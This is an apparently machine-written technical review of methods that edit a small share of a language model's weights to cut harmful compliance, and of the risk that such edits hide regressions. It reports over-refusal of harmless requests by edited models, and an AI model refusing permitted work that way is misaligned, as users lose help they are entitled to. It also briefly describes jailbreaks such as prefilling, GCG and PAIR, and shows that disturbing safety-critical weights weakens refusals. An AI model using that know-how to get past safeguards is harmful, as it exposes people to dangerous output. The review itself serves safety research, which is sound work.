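# Small parameter edits for language model safety: what they gain and what they may break unnoticed

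## What a small safety edit is and what counts as a regression

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers usually make such a model safer by training it further, which can change nearly all of those numbers a little. A safety edit changes only a small, selected part of a trained model's weights to make it safer. The edited fraction is the share of the model's parameters that the edit changes. In this line of work, "safer" means only that the model complies less often with harmful requests, such as requests for malware or for advice on poisoning someone.

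The reported gains are large for the size of the edits. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that retraining 1% of a model's weights cut the success rate of attacks by over 50%. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting as little as 0.0005% of the weights to zero sharply reduced harmful answers. Anyone making or judging such an edit needs to know whether the safety gain is real or depends on a lucky run or lenient scoring. They also need to know whether anything else got worse, including things that nobody thought to test.

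### The weights of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its open-weight Llama 3 family, has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. It is small and by now old, but it is a convenient reference for size because many of the editing experiments use it or a close relative.

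Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. Three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. Each token receives a mixture of the values of the tokens up to that point, weighted by how well its query matches their keys. A fourth matrix, the output matrix, maps this mixture back to 4,096 numbers. The second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on one token at a time. It expands the vector to 14,336 numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 4,096. After the last layer, another matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine what the model writes next.

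Each layer of the 8-billion-parameter model has about 42 million weights in attention and about 176 million in the MLP, for a total of roughly 7 billion across 32 layers. Most of the remaining billion are in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back.

At this scale, an edit of 1% changes 80 million weights and an edit of 0.0005% changes 40,000. Most of the papers group weights into neurons. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a neuron as a single row or column of a weight matrix, which in this model often means 4,096 weights. Eighty million weights would fill about 19,500 such rows, and 40,000 would fill just under ten. Orgad and colleagues score each weight separately, so their 40,000 can be scattered across the whole model.

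### Safety training and refusals

*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's life cycle into data preparation, pre-training, post-training, deployment and use. Pre-training on huge amounts of text gives the model its knowledge, including knowledge that someone could misuse. Post-training includes alignment, which pushes the model towards responses that people prefer. Safety training is the part of alignment that deals with harmful requests. It typically trains the model on such requests paired with refusals, or rewards refusals over compliant answers.

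Researchers disagree about what safety training adds to a model. Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, observe that a model able to fulfil a malicious request must already have the knowledge to do so. They hypothesize that safety training adds only a choice between fulfilling and refusing, and a small stock of standard refusals. To test this, they gave models a harmful question alone, then with the opening of a refusal or of a compliant answer added, and compared the models' internal vectors. The vectors for the question alone were closer to those for the refusal version in safety-trained models, and closer to those for the compliant version in models without safety training. Li and Kim say this evidence is necessary for their hypothesis but not enough to prove it. Orgad and colleagues think safety training changes the model more deeply, and that it also concentrates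 the ability to write harmful answers in a small set of weights that an editor can remove.

A model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the first few tokens strongly influence the rest of the response. If a response begins with an apology, a refusal is likely to follow. If an attacker can make it begin with "Sure, here is how", a safety-trained model will often go on to answer. This attack is called prefilling. It is one of many jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safety training.

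Chance enters at the same point. The model's scores $z_i$ for the possible next tokens become probabilities through

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a decoding setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice. Suppose that only two openings are in play, and that the refusing one scores 2 points higher than the compliant one. At temperature 1 the model opens with the refusal 88% of the time, and at temperature 0.5 it does so 98% of the time. Temperature zero means always taking the likeliest token (greedy decoding), so the refusal always wins. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. With everything else fixed, it determines which way the draw falls, and in the example at temperature 1 about one seed in eight gives the compliant opening. Even greedy decoding is not perfectly repeatable in practice. Larsen (2025),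 in *The Instability of Safety*, ran the same harmful prompts under several seeds at temperature zero and still saw some labels change, which he attributes to rounding differences on graphics processors and to inconsistency in the labelling itself.

### Scoring a refusal

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests, often disguised by a jailbreak, that the model is judged to have fulfilled. A lower ASR is safer. The papers judge responses in quite different ways. Zhao and colleagues search the response for keywords, while Qi and colleagues have GPT-4o, another language model, judge it. Larsen also uses language models as judges, but with three labels (refuse, partly comply, comply) instead of two.

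Orgad and colleagues use StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores each response's harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how willing and specific it is. An average score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers were fully harmful or that all of them were mildly harmful, so it shouldn't be read as an attack success rate (ASR).

The choice of judge matters more for edited models than for ordinary ones, because an edit can damage a model's writing. A keyword rule counts any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. Orgad and colleagues found that it counted their edited models' garbled text as harmful compliance, which made the edit look worse than it was. A judge that labels garbled text as safe would also mislead, because readers would probably take a low ASR to mean that the model refuses politely.

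### Fine-tuning, LoRA and three ways to count

The natural comparison for a safety edit is ordinary fine-tuning: continue training on new examples and let every weight change. The other common comparison is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheaper substitute. LoRA freezes the original matrix $W_0$ and learns an addition to it in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

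$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

Here $x$ is the input vector and $h$ is the output. $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns, where the rank $r$ is a small number the developer picks. For a matrix with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, LoRA trains $r(n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}})$ numbers instead of $n_{\text{in}}n_{\text{out}}$. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses rank 8 and gives 4,096 as a typical dimension. For a square matrix of that size, LoRA then trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough even for GPT-3, whose vectors have 12,288 numbers. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and store the sum, so the finished model has the same size and speed as the original.

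A low-rank update reduces how many numbers the developer trains, but it can still change every entry in the matrix, so claims about "small" changes need care. At rank one, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a$, so 8,192 numbers define the whole update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ changes by $b_i a_j$, so all 16.8 million entries change unless $b$ or $a$ contains zeros. The table applies the same arithmetic to every attention and MLP matrix in one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

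| Matrix | Shape | Weights it can alter | Numbers trained at rank one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million | 8,192 |
| Key | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4.2 million | 5,120 |
| Value | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4.2 million | 5,120 |
| Output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million | 8,192 |
| MLP (three matrices) | 4,096 × 14,336 each | 176.2 million | 55,296 |
| Whole layer | | 218.1 million | 81,920 |

A developer using LoRA over 32 layers would train 2.6 million numbers, equal to 0.03% of the model's parameter count, but could change about 87% of its weights. Measured by the share of weights changed, this is a far larger edit than retraining 1% of the weights in place.

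A third count includes only parameters added to the model. Zhao and colleagues list zero for their own method and 27.5 million or more for a rival. Their method still changes existing weights, though under 1% of them. *NeST* (2026) learns fewer values than the number of weights it changes, because it sorts safety-related neurons into clusters and learns one shared update per cluster. None of these counts is wrong, but a comparison between papers has to use the same one throughout.

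### Why a small edit can have a large effect

Every prompt passes through the edited weights, including harmless questions about cooking or tax law. For an input $x$, the rank-one update changes the matrix's output by $b(a\cdot x)$, the column $b$ scaled by how far $x$ lines up with $a$. This change is zero only when $x$ is at right angles to $a$, and many harmless questions will have some component along $a$. Even changing one weight by $\delta$ shifts one output number by $\delta x_j$ for every token whose $j$-th input is not zero.

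How much such a shift matters depends on where the weight sits. Qi and colleagues write $S(\theta)$ for the average safety score of a model with weights $\theta$ over a collection of harmful prompts, and approximate the effect of a change in the weights by

$$\Delta S \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i}\,\Delta\theta_i.$$

Each term is a gradient, which measures how sensitive the score is to one weight, multiplied by how far that weight moves. A few thousand weights with large gradients, all moved in the helpful direction, can therefore change the score a lot, while millions with gradients near zero contribute almost nothing.

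To check this, Qi and colleagues added random noise to parts of several models and measured the ASR. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model it stood at 15.3% before any noise, on HarmBench (a standard collection of harmful requests). Noise on a random 5% of the weights raised it to 16.5%. Noise on just 0.1%, chosen as the weights most critical to safety, raised it to 42.4%. One fiftieth as many weights had more than twenty times the effect. (The formula does not fully explain this result. If the noise was centred on zero, as is usual, then to first order it should raise safety as often as lower it. The steady damage presumably comes from the higher-order terms that the approximation drops, which also matter when an edit moves weights a long way, for example to zero.)

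Those experiments damage safety and don't establish that location matters equally for improving it, but two other results suggest that it does. When Orgad and colleagues deleted random weights, matched to their chosen ones in number and magnitude, the model remained as harmful as the unedited one. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that, in vision-language models, training the neurons identified as safety-related worked better than training an equal share of random neurons from the same layers.

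### Regressions

The formula holds for any smooth score. If $S$ is replaced with accuracy at arithmetic or willingness to discuss medication, the formula predicts the same edit's effect on that score, using different gradients. These gradients aren't necessarily small where the safety gradients are large. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that the neurons behind safety and those behind helpfulness overlap heavily, and offered this as a possible explanation of the alignment tax, the loss of usefulness that often comes with safety training.

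A regression is something the unedited model did acceptably and the edited model does worse. A mistake that both versions make is therefore not a regression. Refusing a harmful request that the unedited model fulfilled does not count either, because that is the purpose of the edit. In borderline cases, such as requests for copyrighted text, whether a change counts as a regression depends on what the developer wants the model to do, and it is better to decide that before looking at the results.

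The first regression to expect from a safety edit is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. ASR cannot detect it, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect ASR of zero. Orgad and colleagues report over-refusal as a side effect of their edit. Their edited models did worst on instruction-following tests and also refused ordinary questions about personal finance more often.

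A hidden regression is one that the tests run on the edited model do not show. The tests may not cover the affected behaviour, or they may report only an average that hides the loss. Orgad and colleagues found the refusals on finance because they asked the edited models harmless financial questions. Benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics alone would not have shown these refusals.

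## Choosing which parameters to edit

A developer who wants to edit a small share of a model's weights, such as 1%, must first choose which ones. The usual approach starts with an identification dataset, a collection of harmful prompts with or without responses. The developer scores every weight or neuron by how much it matters to the model's behaviour on that dataset, and keeps those with the highest scores. Some developers then drop those that also score highly on ordinary text. Researchers call the selected parameters safety-critical parameters, safety neurons or a safety region. The selection depends on the score, the cut-off and the dataset as well as on the model, although these names suggest a fixed part of the model that any good method would find.

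### Scoring by removal

The most direct way to learn whether a neuron matters is to take it out and see what changes. Zhao and colleagues score a neuron $N$ in layer $i$, for a harmful prompt $x$, by

$$\text{Imp}(N \mid x)=\lVert h_{\setminus N,i}(x)-h_i(x)\rVert_2 .$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the hidden state, meaning the vectors that layer $i$ passes on, and $h_{\setminus N,i}(x)$ is the hidden state when the neuron's weights are set to zero. The double bars give the length of the difference. A neuron counts as a safety neuron only if its score passes a threshold for every prompt in the dataset.

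Removing neurons one at a time would be very slow, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has over a million of them. Zhao and colleagues avoid this with some algebra. In the MLP, the output for one token is a sum $\sum_k a_k w_k$, where $a_k$ is the $k$-th number in the expanded vector and $w_k$ is the matching row of the matrix that shrinks it again. Removing neuron $k$ deletes one term, so its score, the size of the change in the output, is $|a_k|\,\lVert w_k\rVert$. One ordinary run of the model therefore gives the scores of all the MLP neurons. For the query and key matrices, they use an approximation that measures the change in the attention weights instead of in the layer's output.

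A neuron must pass on every prompt to be selected, so the selected set shrinks as the dataset grows. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, 8,912 neurons passed with 10 prompts, 2,329 with 200 and 2,314 with 800. Zhao and colleagues conclude that 200 prompts are enough. The plateau suggests that more prompts from the same collection would change little, but a different collection could give different neurons.

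Computing this score doesn't require an example of a correct response, but the score isn't specific to safety. A neuron that helps the model parse English will change the hidden state on every prompt, harmful or harmless.

Two other scores, SNIP and Wanda, come from pruning, which makes models smaller by deleting the weights that matter least. Wei, Huang and colleagues, in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), used them to find the weights that matter most to refusals. Both apply to single weights. For SNIP, the developer pairs each harmful prompt with a safe response and computes the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is lower the more probable the model finds that response. Deleting a weight $\theta_i$ moves it by $-\theta_i$, so to first order the size of the change in the loss is the weight times its gradient:

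$$\text{SNIP}(\theta_i)=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\theta_i\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right| .$$

Wanda needs no gradient. Deleting the weight $W_{ij}$, which connects input $j$ to output $i$, changes that output by $W_{ij}x_j$ on each token. If $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ over all the tokens of the safe responses, the total size of the change is

$$\text{Wanda}(W_{ij})=|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2 .$$

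This score takes little compute, but it only measures a weight's effect on the output of one matrix. A weight can score highly even if that output doesn't affect whether the model refuses.

### Expected Safety Impact

Qi and colleagues start from the same first-order formula and replace both of its ingredients. Their score, Expected Safety Impact (ESI), is

$$\text{ESI}(\theta_i)=\left|\sigma(\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i}\right| ,$$

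where $S$ is again the model's average safety score on harmful prompts, and $\sigma(\theta_i)$ is a standard deviation that stands in for how far the weight is likely to move.

The choice of multiplier can reverse a ranking. Suppose that weight A has the value 0.001 and a gradient of 5, that weight B has the value 0.5 and a gradient of 0.02, and that the standard deviation is 0.02 for both. Weight times gradient gives A 0.005 and B 0.01, so B ranks higher. Standard deviation times gradient gives A 0.1 and B 0.0004, so A ranks higher by a factor of 250. Deleting A would indeed achieve little, since it is almost zero already, but training could move it away from zero. SNIP and Wanda therefore seem better suited to choosing weights to delete, and ESI to choosing weights to retrain. (All of these scores drop the sign, so they don't indicate which direction of change would help; a developer who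 deletes weights may want to keep it.)

$\sigma$ calls for caution, partly because Qi and colleagues don't specify which group of weights they compute it over. A single weight in a finished model has only one value, so the standard deviation has to come from a group. If the group is the matrix, $\sigma$ leaves the ranking inside each matrix unchanged and only affects how many weights each matrix contributes. It is also unclear how well $\sigma$ predicts how far a weight will move during retraining. Qi and colleagues retrain with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales gradients so that different weights take steps of roughly similar size, which would be a reason to use the same multiplier everywhere. Their comparisons with older scores change both the multiplier and the safety measure, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

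The reason for replacing $\mathcal{L}$ with $S$ is clearer. SNIP measures the probability that the model assigns to a refusal somebody else wrote. Qi and colleagues instead sample prompts from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful instructions, and let the model answer them. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, then estimates the probability that each answer is safe. This also works for a model without safety training, which would rarely write the refusals that SNIP needs.

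$S$ has no useful gradient. A tiny change to a weight slightly changes the scores of the possible next tokens, but nearly always leaves the chosen token the same. The judge then receives the same text and gives the same verdict, so the derivative is zero.

Qi and colleagues get round this with the Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the chosen token with a mixture of tokens:

$$\tilde{y}=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{l+g}{\tau}\right).$$

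The vector $l$ holds the model's scores for all tokens, $g$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, and $\tau$ is a temperature, separate from the one used for decoding. Adding Gumbel noise to the scores and taking the highest-scoring token is equivalent to sampling from the model's own probabilities. The softmax replaces the choice of a single token with weights over all tokens that vary smoothly with the scores.

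In the earlier example, the opening "Sorry" has a score of 2 and "Sure" has a score of 0. If the noise adds 0.3 and 0.9, the noisy scores are 2.3 and 0.9, so ordinary sampling would pick "Sorry". At $\tau=0.5$ the mixture is 94% "Sorry" and 6% "Sure", and a small change in either score changes these percentages. The judge receives the mixture as input, so its verdict changes smoothly with the model's weights, and the usual chain rule gives the gradient. At $\tau=0.1$ the mixture is more than 99.999% "Sorry", which is closer to real text, but in this example it is over 10,000 times less sensitive to the scores. In general, a low temperature makes the mixture more like real text but makes the gradient nearly zero for most draws of the noise.

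The judge may still use a different vocabulary from the model being edited, so Qi and colleagues use a matrix of zeros and ones to match identical tokens and drop any token without an exact match. When they replaced Llama Guard with GPTFuzz, a classifier from a different model family, disturbing the top-ranked weights still weakened safety, and the results changed by less than 3 percentage points. This suggests that the choice of judge isn't critical, although two judges could select different weights with equal effect.

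### Removing the weights that ordinary tasks need

Recognising that a request is harmful requires understanding it, so weights that matter for language in general will score highly on harmful prompts. A common remedy is to compute the same score on harmless text and exclude from the edit any weights that score highly on both.

In one variant of their method, Zhao and colleagues run their neuron-removal score on Wikipedia articles to find what they call foundation neurons, and then edit only the safety neurons that are not among them. They report that this left too few safety neurons to protect the model fully during later training. This result is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that safety neurons are specific to safety, which they base on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic.

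Wei and colleagues select the top $q$% of weights by safety score, then exclude any that are also in the top $p$% by utility score. The result depends on $p$. A weight that is in the top $q$% for safety and ranks 3% from the top for utility is selected when $p$ is 2 and excluded when $p$ is 4.

Li and Kim score each neuron by how much its activation varies across a dataset, multiplied by the squared size of the weights it feeds into. They then rank neurons by safety score minus utility score, so they do not need a separate utility cut-off. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, they class 1.3% of neurons as serving safety only, 13.3% as serving utility only, 14.9% as redundant and 70.6% as serving both. They chose these group sizes by trying several and comparing test results, so the 1.3% depends partly on where they stopped. Even so, the size of the shared group makes it doubtful that any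 cut-off could separate safety from everything else. Qi and colleagues do not subtract a utility score, so their top 1% can include weights that ordinary tasks also need.

Subtraction protects only the weights that the harmless text uses. For their utility dataset, Wei and colleagues took general instructions and filtered out any examples containing sensitive phrases. That filter keeps refusals out of the data, but it presumably also removes many harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Those are the questions an edited model is most likely to start refusing, and the weights that help it answer them may not be protected.

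### Where the selected weights sit

Different methods locate safety in different parts of the model. Zhao and colleagues place it in the early layers, roughly the first 10 of 32 in Llama 2 and Mistral models and the first 16 in Llama 3. In Llama 2, they find 77% of the safety neurons in attention and 23% in the MLPs. They think this split makes sense because the model understands a request mostly through attention, while the MLPs mostly retrieve knowledge. SafeLayer, a 2025 method that selects whole layers, locates safety in consecutive middle layers.

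Qi and colleagues also point to the middle layers in ordinary (dense) models, particularly the value matrices and many of the MLP weights. In mixture-of-experts models, where each layer has many alternative MLPs (called experts) and uses only a few for each token, they report the highest scores in the experts of the late layers. A developer therefore can't assume that a location found in a dense model will carry over to a mixture-of-experts model.

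Some of the disagreement comes from the scores. The neuron-removal score measures how the model processes a harmful prompt, whereas ESI measures the effect on the response, and the weights for reading a request could plausibly sit earlier than the weights for answering it. The cut-offs also matter. Wei and colleagues take the top few percent within each matrix, which spreads the selection evenly over the model, so it can't show where in the model the important weights are concentrated. The code that Zhao and colleagues released uses a fixed number of neurons per matrix, so every matrix supplies candidates regardless of how much it matters. Qi and colleagues rank all weights together, which allows some layers to dominate, but the unexplained $\sigma$ influences which ones do.

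A different kind of measurement also provides evidence against a single location. Li and Kim compared internal vectors for refusing and complying continuations, and found a large difference in every layer of safety-trained models, including the earliest. This result gives little support to the idea of a self-contained band of layers, although a signal can be visible in layers that don't produce it.

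### Do different datasets select the same weights?

A more basic problem would arise if the same method, on the same model, selected different weights whenever the prompts changed. Li, Su and colleagues tested four published methods for this problem in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026. They argue that a safety region should have three properties: changing it changes the model's safety, changing it leaves other abilities alone, and different datasets used to identify it lead to the same region. Earlier work had checked the first two to some extent, and Li and colleagues checked the third.

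For each method, they took the original paper's identification dataset and drew nine more of the same size from public collections of harmful questions. Dataset size ranged from 128 examples for SNIP and Wanda to 2,000 for NLSR, a method that works on LoRA updates. They ran the method once on each dataset and measured the overlap as intersection over union, which is the number of items in all ten selections divided by the number in at least one. This ratio is 1 if all ten selections are identical. They then removed the items that the same method selected on harmless instructions and measured the overlap again. The ranges in the table cover several models and, for SNIP and Wanda, several cut-offs.

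| Method | What it selects | Ten-way overlap | After removing utility items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neuron removal | Rows or columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | LoRA weights | 0.39 and 0.45 | 0.08 and 0.09 |
| NLSR on Mistral | LoRA weights | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| SafeLayer | Whole layers | Not reproducible | Not reproducible |

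Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable region that is independent of the dataset. That conclusion seems right, but the overlap figures make the selections look less similar than they are. For example, ten selections of 100 weights each could share a core of 80, with each adding 20 weights that appear in no other selection. The intersection is 80 and the union is 80 + 200 = 280, so the ten-way overlap is 0.29, near the bottom of the main range. However, any two of the selections share 80 of the 120 weights in their union, an overlap of 0.67, which most people would call similar.

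The example is only one arrangement that gives a score of 0.29, and the true core could be smaller. If the leftover weights recur in most of the selections instead of only one, a core of about 30 gives the same score. But if ten selections of equal size have a ten-way overlap of 0.28, the average pair must overlap by at least 0.49. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights, or even 9%, would have almost no ten-way overlap. The selections from different datasets therefore share many weights, but they differ enough that no single run gives a definitive list.

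Wanda is the most consistent method across datasets, but one of its two factors is the size of the weight, which is the same for every dataset. Some of its agreement may therefore reflect which weights are large rather than which matter to safety. Its overlap falls by about half after the utility items are subtracted, as one would expect if general-purpose weights produced much of the agreement. The overlap for the neuron-removal score falls further. The datasets agree least on the items that remain after subtraction, which are the ones that should be specific to safety.

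The 0.01 for NLSR on Mistral is too low for the shared-core example to rescue, since the core could be at most about 9 weights in 100. It is weak evidence about the model itself, though. NLSR trains a LoRA update $BA$ and selects large entries of $A$ and $B$ separately. For any invertible matrix $Q$ of the right size,

$$(BQ)(Q^{-1}A)=BA,$$

so two training runs can learn exactly the same change to the model with completely different entries in $A$ and $B$. Comparing positions in those matrices may then show disagreement where there is none. This doesn't explain why the other two models did better, and differences in how training went could play a part.

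SafeLayer has two stages, and only the second failed. In the first, the developer compares the internal vectors for harmful and harmless questions layer by layer to find the middle layers where they begin to diverge. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with all ten datasets. The second stage is meant to find the exact edges of this band by scaling layers up or down and counting how often the model refuses harmless questions. The original code for counting refusals was not available, so they wrote a keyword rule and a GPT-4 judge. The GPT-4 judge agreed closely with a human, but neither version reproduced the published refusal count for Llama 2. With other sets of questions, the peaks that should mark the upper edge of the band in Llama 2 fell at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29. A rough middle band seems to exist, but the method does not locate its edges.

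### What the choice of dataset changes

The nine added datasets came from one source. For the neuron-removal method on Llama 3, with utility neurons removed, Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time. When a dataset from the common source came last, it reduced the overlap by only 3.3%, and the selection appeared to have converged, but the original paper's dataset reduced it by 23.7% when added last. The plateau that Zhao and colleagues saw at 200 prompts could well be similar, because all of their prompts came from one collection.

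Li and colleagues also built datasets that each contained a single type of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. SNIP and Wanda selected more similar weights for datasets with more similar content, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. These correlations come from only five datasets, whose ten pairs are not independent, so the exact values are not very reliable. For the neuron-removal method, with twelve datasets, the correlation was much weaker, at 0.12 to 0.28.

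The language of the prompts may affect which weights are selected more than their topic does. Zhao and colleagues selected safety neurons separately with English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese prompts, and found that one language's neurons usually included less than 30% of another's. For two sets of equal size, that is an intersection over union below 0.18. A developer who selects weights with English prompts alone has little reason to expect them to be the right ones for Thai. The datasets in the stability study were all mainly English, and its models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, so the study may understate how much the selection would vary in a large multilingual model.

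### Whether an edit needs a unique region

An edit can succeed even if small changes in the prompts change which weights are selected. To first order, its effect is the sum of the selected weights' contributions, and very different sets can have similar sums. Suppose a method selects 10,000 weights, where 9,000 clearly score highest and another 10,000 are nearly tied for the last 1,000 places. A small change in the prompts will change which of the tied weights are selected and lower the overlap, but the edit will work about equally well. Li and colleagues allow for something like this when they suggest that a safety region might be a rough area without a precise boundary. They also present their result as a finding about the methods' consistency and do not deny that the methods work.

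Uniqueness matters more when the goal is to protect safety by freezing the selected weights during later training. If other weights can take over the same function, or undo it, freezing one set may not be enough. Published results conflict. Wei and colleagues found that freezing did not help, while Li and Kim found that it did, and that it helped most when they also froze the neurons that serve both safety and utility.

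An unstable selection is a problem even for an ordinary edit, because two selections with the same effect on refusals can contain different general-purpose weights, and the edits could then damage different abilities. A developer would learn more by repeating the selection with a second dataset, making both edits and comparing the edited models than by measuring only the overlap between the two selections. Li and colleagues leave the relationship between overlap and actual safety to future work.

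### The random-selection control

A good result from selected weights doesn't show that the selection helped, because training on refusals will make a model refuse more even if the weights are chosen at random. When Qi and colleagues retrained a random 1% of the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had no safety training, its attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench fell from 41.2% to 34.8% with one training set and to 32.7% with another. If a paper reported only the drop to 32.7%, and the weights had been carefully scored, the scoring would look modestly successful. The scoring contributes only what the selected weights achieve beyond a random set, and in Qi and colleagues' experiments that difference was large.

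Zhao and colleagues compared their safety neurons with random neurons when testing whether the safety neurons mattered, but not when training them. Their training results therefore don't show how much of the benefit came from the choice of neurons and how much came from training on refusals. Qi and colleagues later ran that comparison and found that selecting neurons by neuron removal worked better than selecting them at random.

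How a developer draws the random weights also affects what the control can show. Qi and colleagues draw them uniformly from the whole model. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, about 81% of the weights in each layer are in the MLP and only 2% are in the value matrix, so a uniform draw selects mostly MLP weights. If the weights selected by score cluster in the value matrices of the middle layers, editing them could work better than editing random weights simply because those matrices are a good place to edit. A stricter control draws the same number of random weights from each matrix as the scoring method selected there. If editing the selected weights works only slightly better than this control, a developer could skip the scoring and choose a few matrices instead.

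A further control would edit weights that score highly on harmless text, because weights with large gradients may be easy to train for almost any purpose. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2025), related work that Li and colleagues cite, found that the directions in which alignment moves a model's weights amplify safe and useful behaviour equally. If editing weights chosen for their importance to cooking questions reduced harmful answers as much as editing the "safety-critical" weights did, the edit might still be worth making, but it would be wrong to call those weights safety-critical.

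## Training only the selected parameters

Once a developer has chosen the weights, the most direct next step is to fine-tune the model as usual but let only those weights change. The developer collects pairs of a prompt $x$ and a desired response $y$, typically a harmful request and a refusal, and computes the standard training loss over the $N$ pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

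The inner sum runs over the tokens $y_t$ of the response, each predicted from the prompt and the tokens before it. Ordinary training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Masked fine-tuning multiplies each gradient by a number $m_i$, which is 1 for the selected weights and 0 for all others:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i-\eta\,m_i\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

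Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. The loss still depends on the whole model, so training has to find values for the selected weights that produce refusals while all the other weights stay fixed.

The AdamW optimiser shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including weights whose gradient is zero, so a developer who masks only the gradients may still change the whole model a little. With the settings Qi and colleagues used, each step shrinks the weights by two parts in 100 million, which is too small to matter, but stronger shrinkage over a longer run could add up.

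### Four versions of the method

In SN-Tune, Zhao and colleagues train only the neurons selected by their removal score, using 50 documents in which a model refuses a harmful question. Training takes two to four minutes, with one pass (epoch) through the documents at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Their paper gives the edited fraction as about 0.5% in one place and 0.1% in another.

Qi and colleagues call their method Safety Enhancement Tuning (SET). It trains the top 1% of weights by Expected Safety Impact for 100 steps of eight examples each, with a learning rate 20 times that of SN-Tune. They tried two training sets. CB-Safety pairs harmful requests with plain refusals, while R1-Safety uses responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that also include reasoning about why the request is harmful. They trained base models, which have been through pre-training but not safety training.

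Zhao, Ke and Huang (2025) introduced SafeTuning in *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons*. (This is a different Zhao from the one behind SN-Tune.) SafeTuning selects MLP neurons that respond strongly to harmful prompts, then drops those that also respond strongly to harmless ones. To create training data, Zhao, Ke and Huang push the model's internal activations towards refusal while it answers 300 harmful prompts, and record the refusals. They use the model's own refusals because public fine-tuning datasets often shift a model's word choices in ways unrelated to safety. Their often-quoted figure of less than 0.1% of neurons comes from a side experiment on one model. The main results start from the top 3% of neurons, and the paper doesn't give the fraction left after dropping those that also respond to harmless prompts.

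*NeST* departs furthest from plain masking. It selects MLP neurons whose activity helps a simple classifier tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and groups neurons that respond to similar prompts into clusters. If $w_i$ is the column of weights for neuron $i$, and $c(i)$ is its cluster, the edited column is

$$w_i' = w_i + u_{c(i)} .$$

Training changes only the vectors $u_c$, one per cluster. The gradient for $u_c$ is the sum of the gradients of all the neurons in the cluster, so sharing a vector works best when those gradients point in similar directions. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the neurons' gradients were more alike within clusters than between them.

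Across the ten text models in *NeST*, the method trains 0.4 million numbers on average. The average rises to 5.3 million when each selected neuron gets its own update, so the edit changes about 5.3 million weights, or 0.07% of the 7.6 billion parameters in an average model. Training is much longer than in the other methods. The dataset has 20,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless questions with helpful answers. Training runs over 95% of it five times, so the model is trained on about 95,000 examples, counting repeats, compared with 800 for SET and 50 for SN-Tune.

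### The reported drop in harmful answers

The best-known SN-Tune result is for Llama3-8B-Instruct, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after Meta's safety training. Zhao and colleagues sent it harmful requests directly and through three kinds of jailbreak. GCG adds an optimised string of characters to the request, AutoDAN searches for a readable jailbreak prompt, and PAIR has another language model keep rewriting the request. After SN-Tune, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 65.5% to 2.0%. It fell from 70.8% to 4.5% on a Mistral model and from 93.5% to 3.0% on Vicuna-13B, a chat model built on Llama 2.

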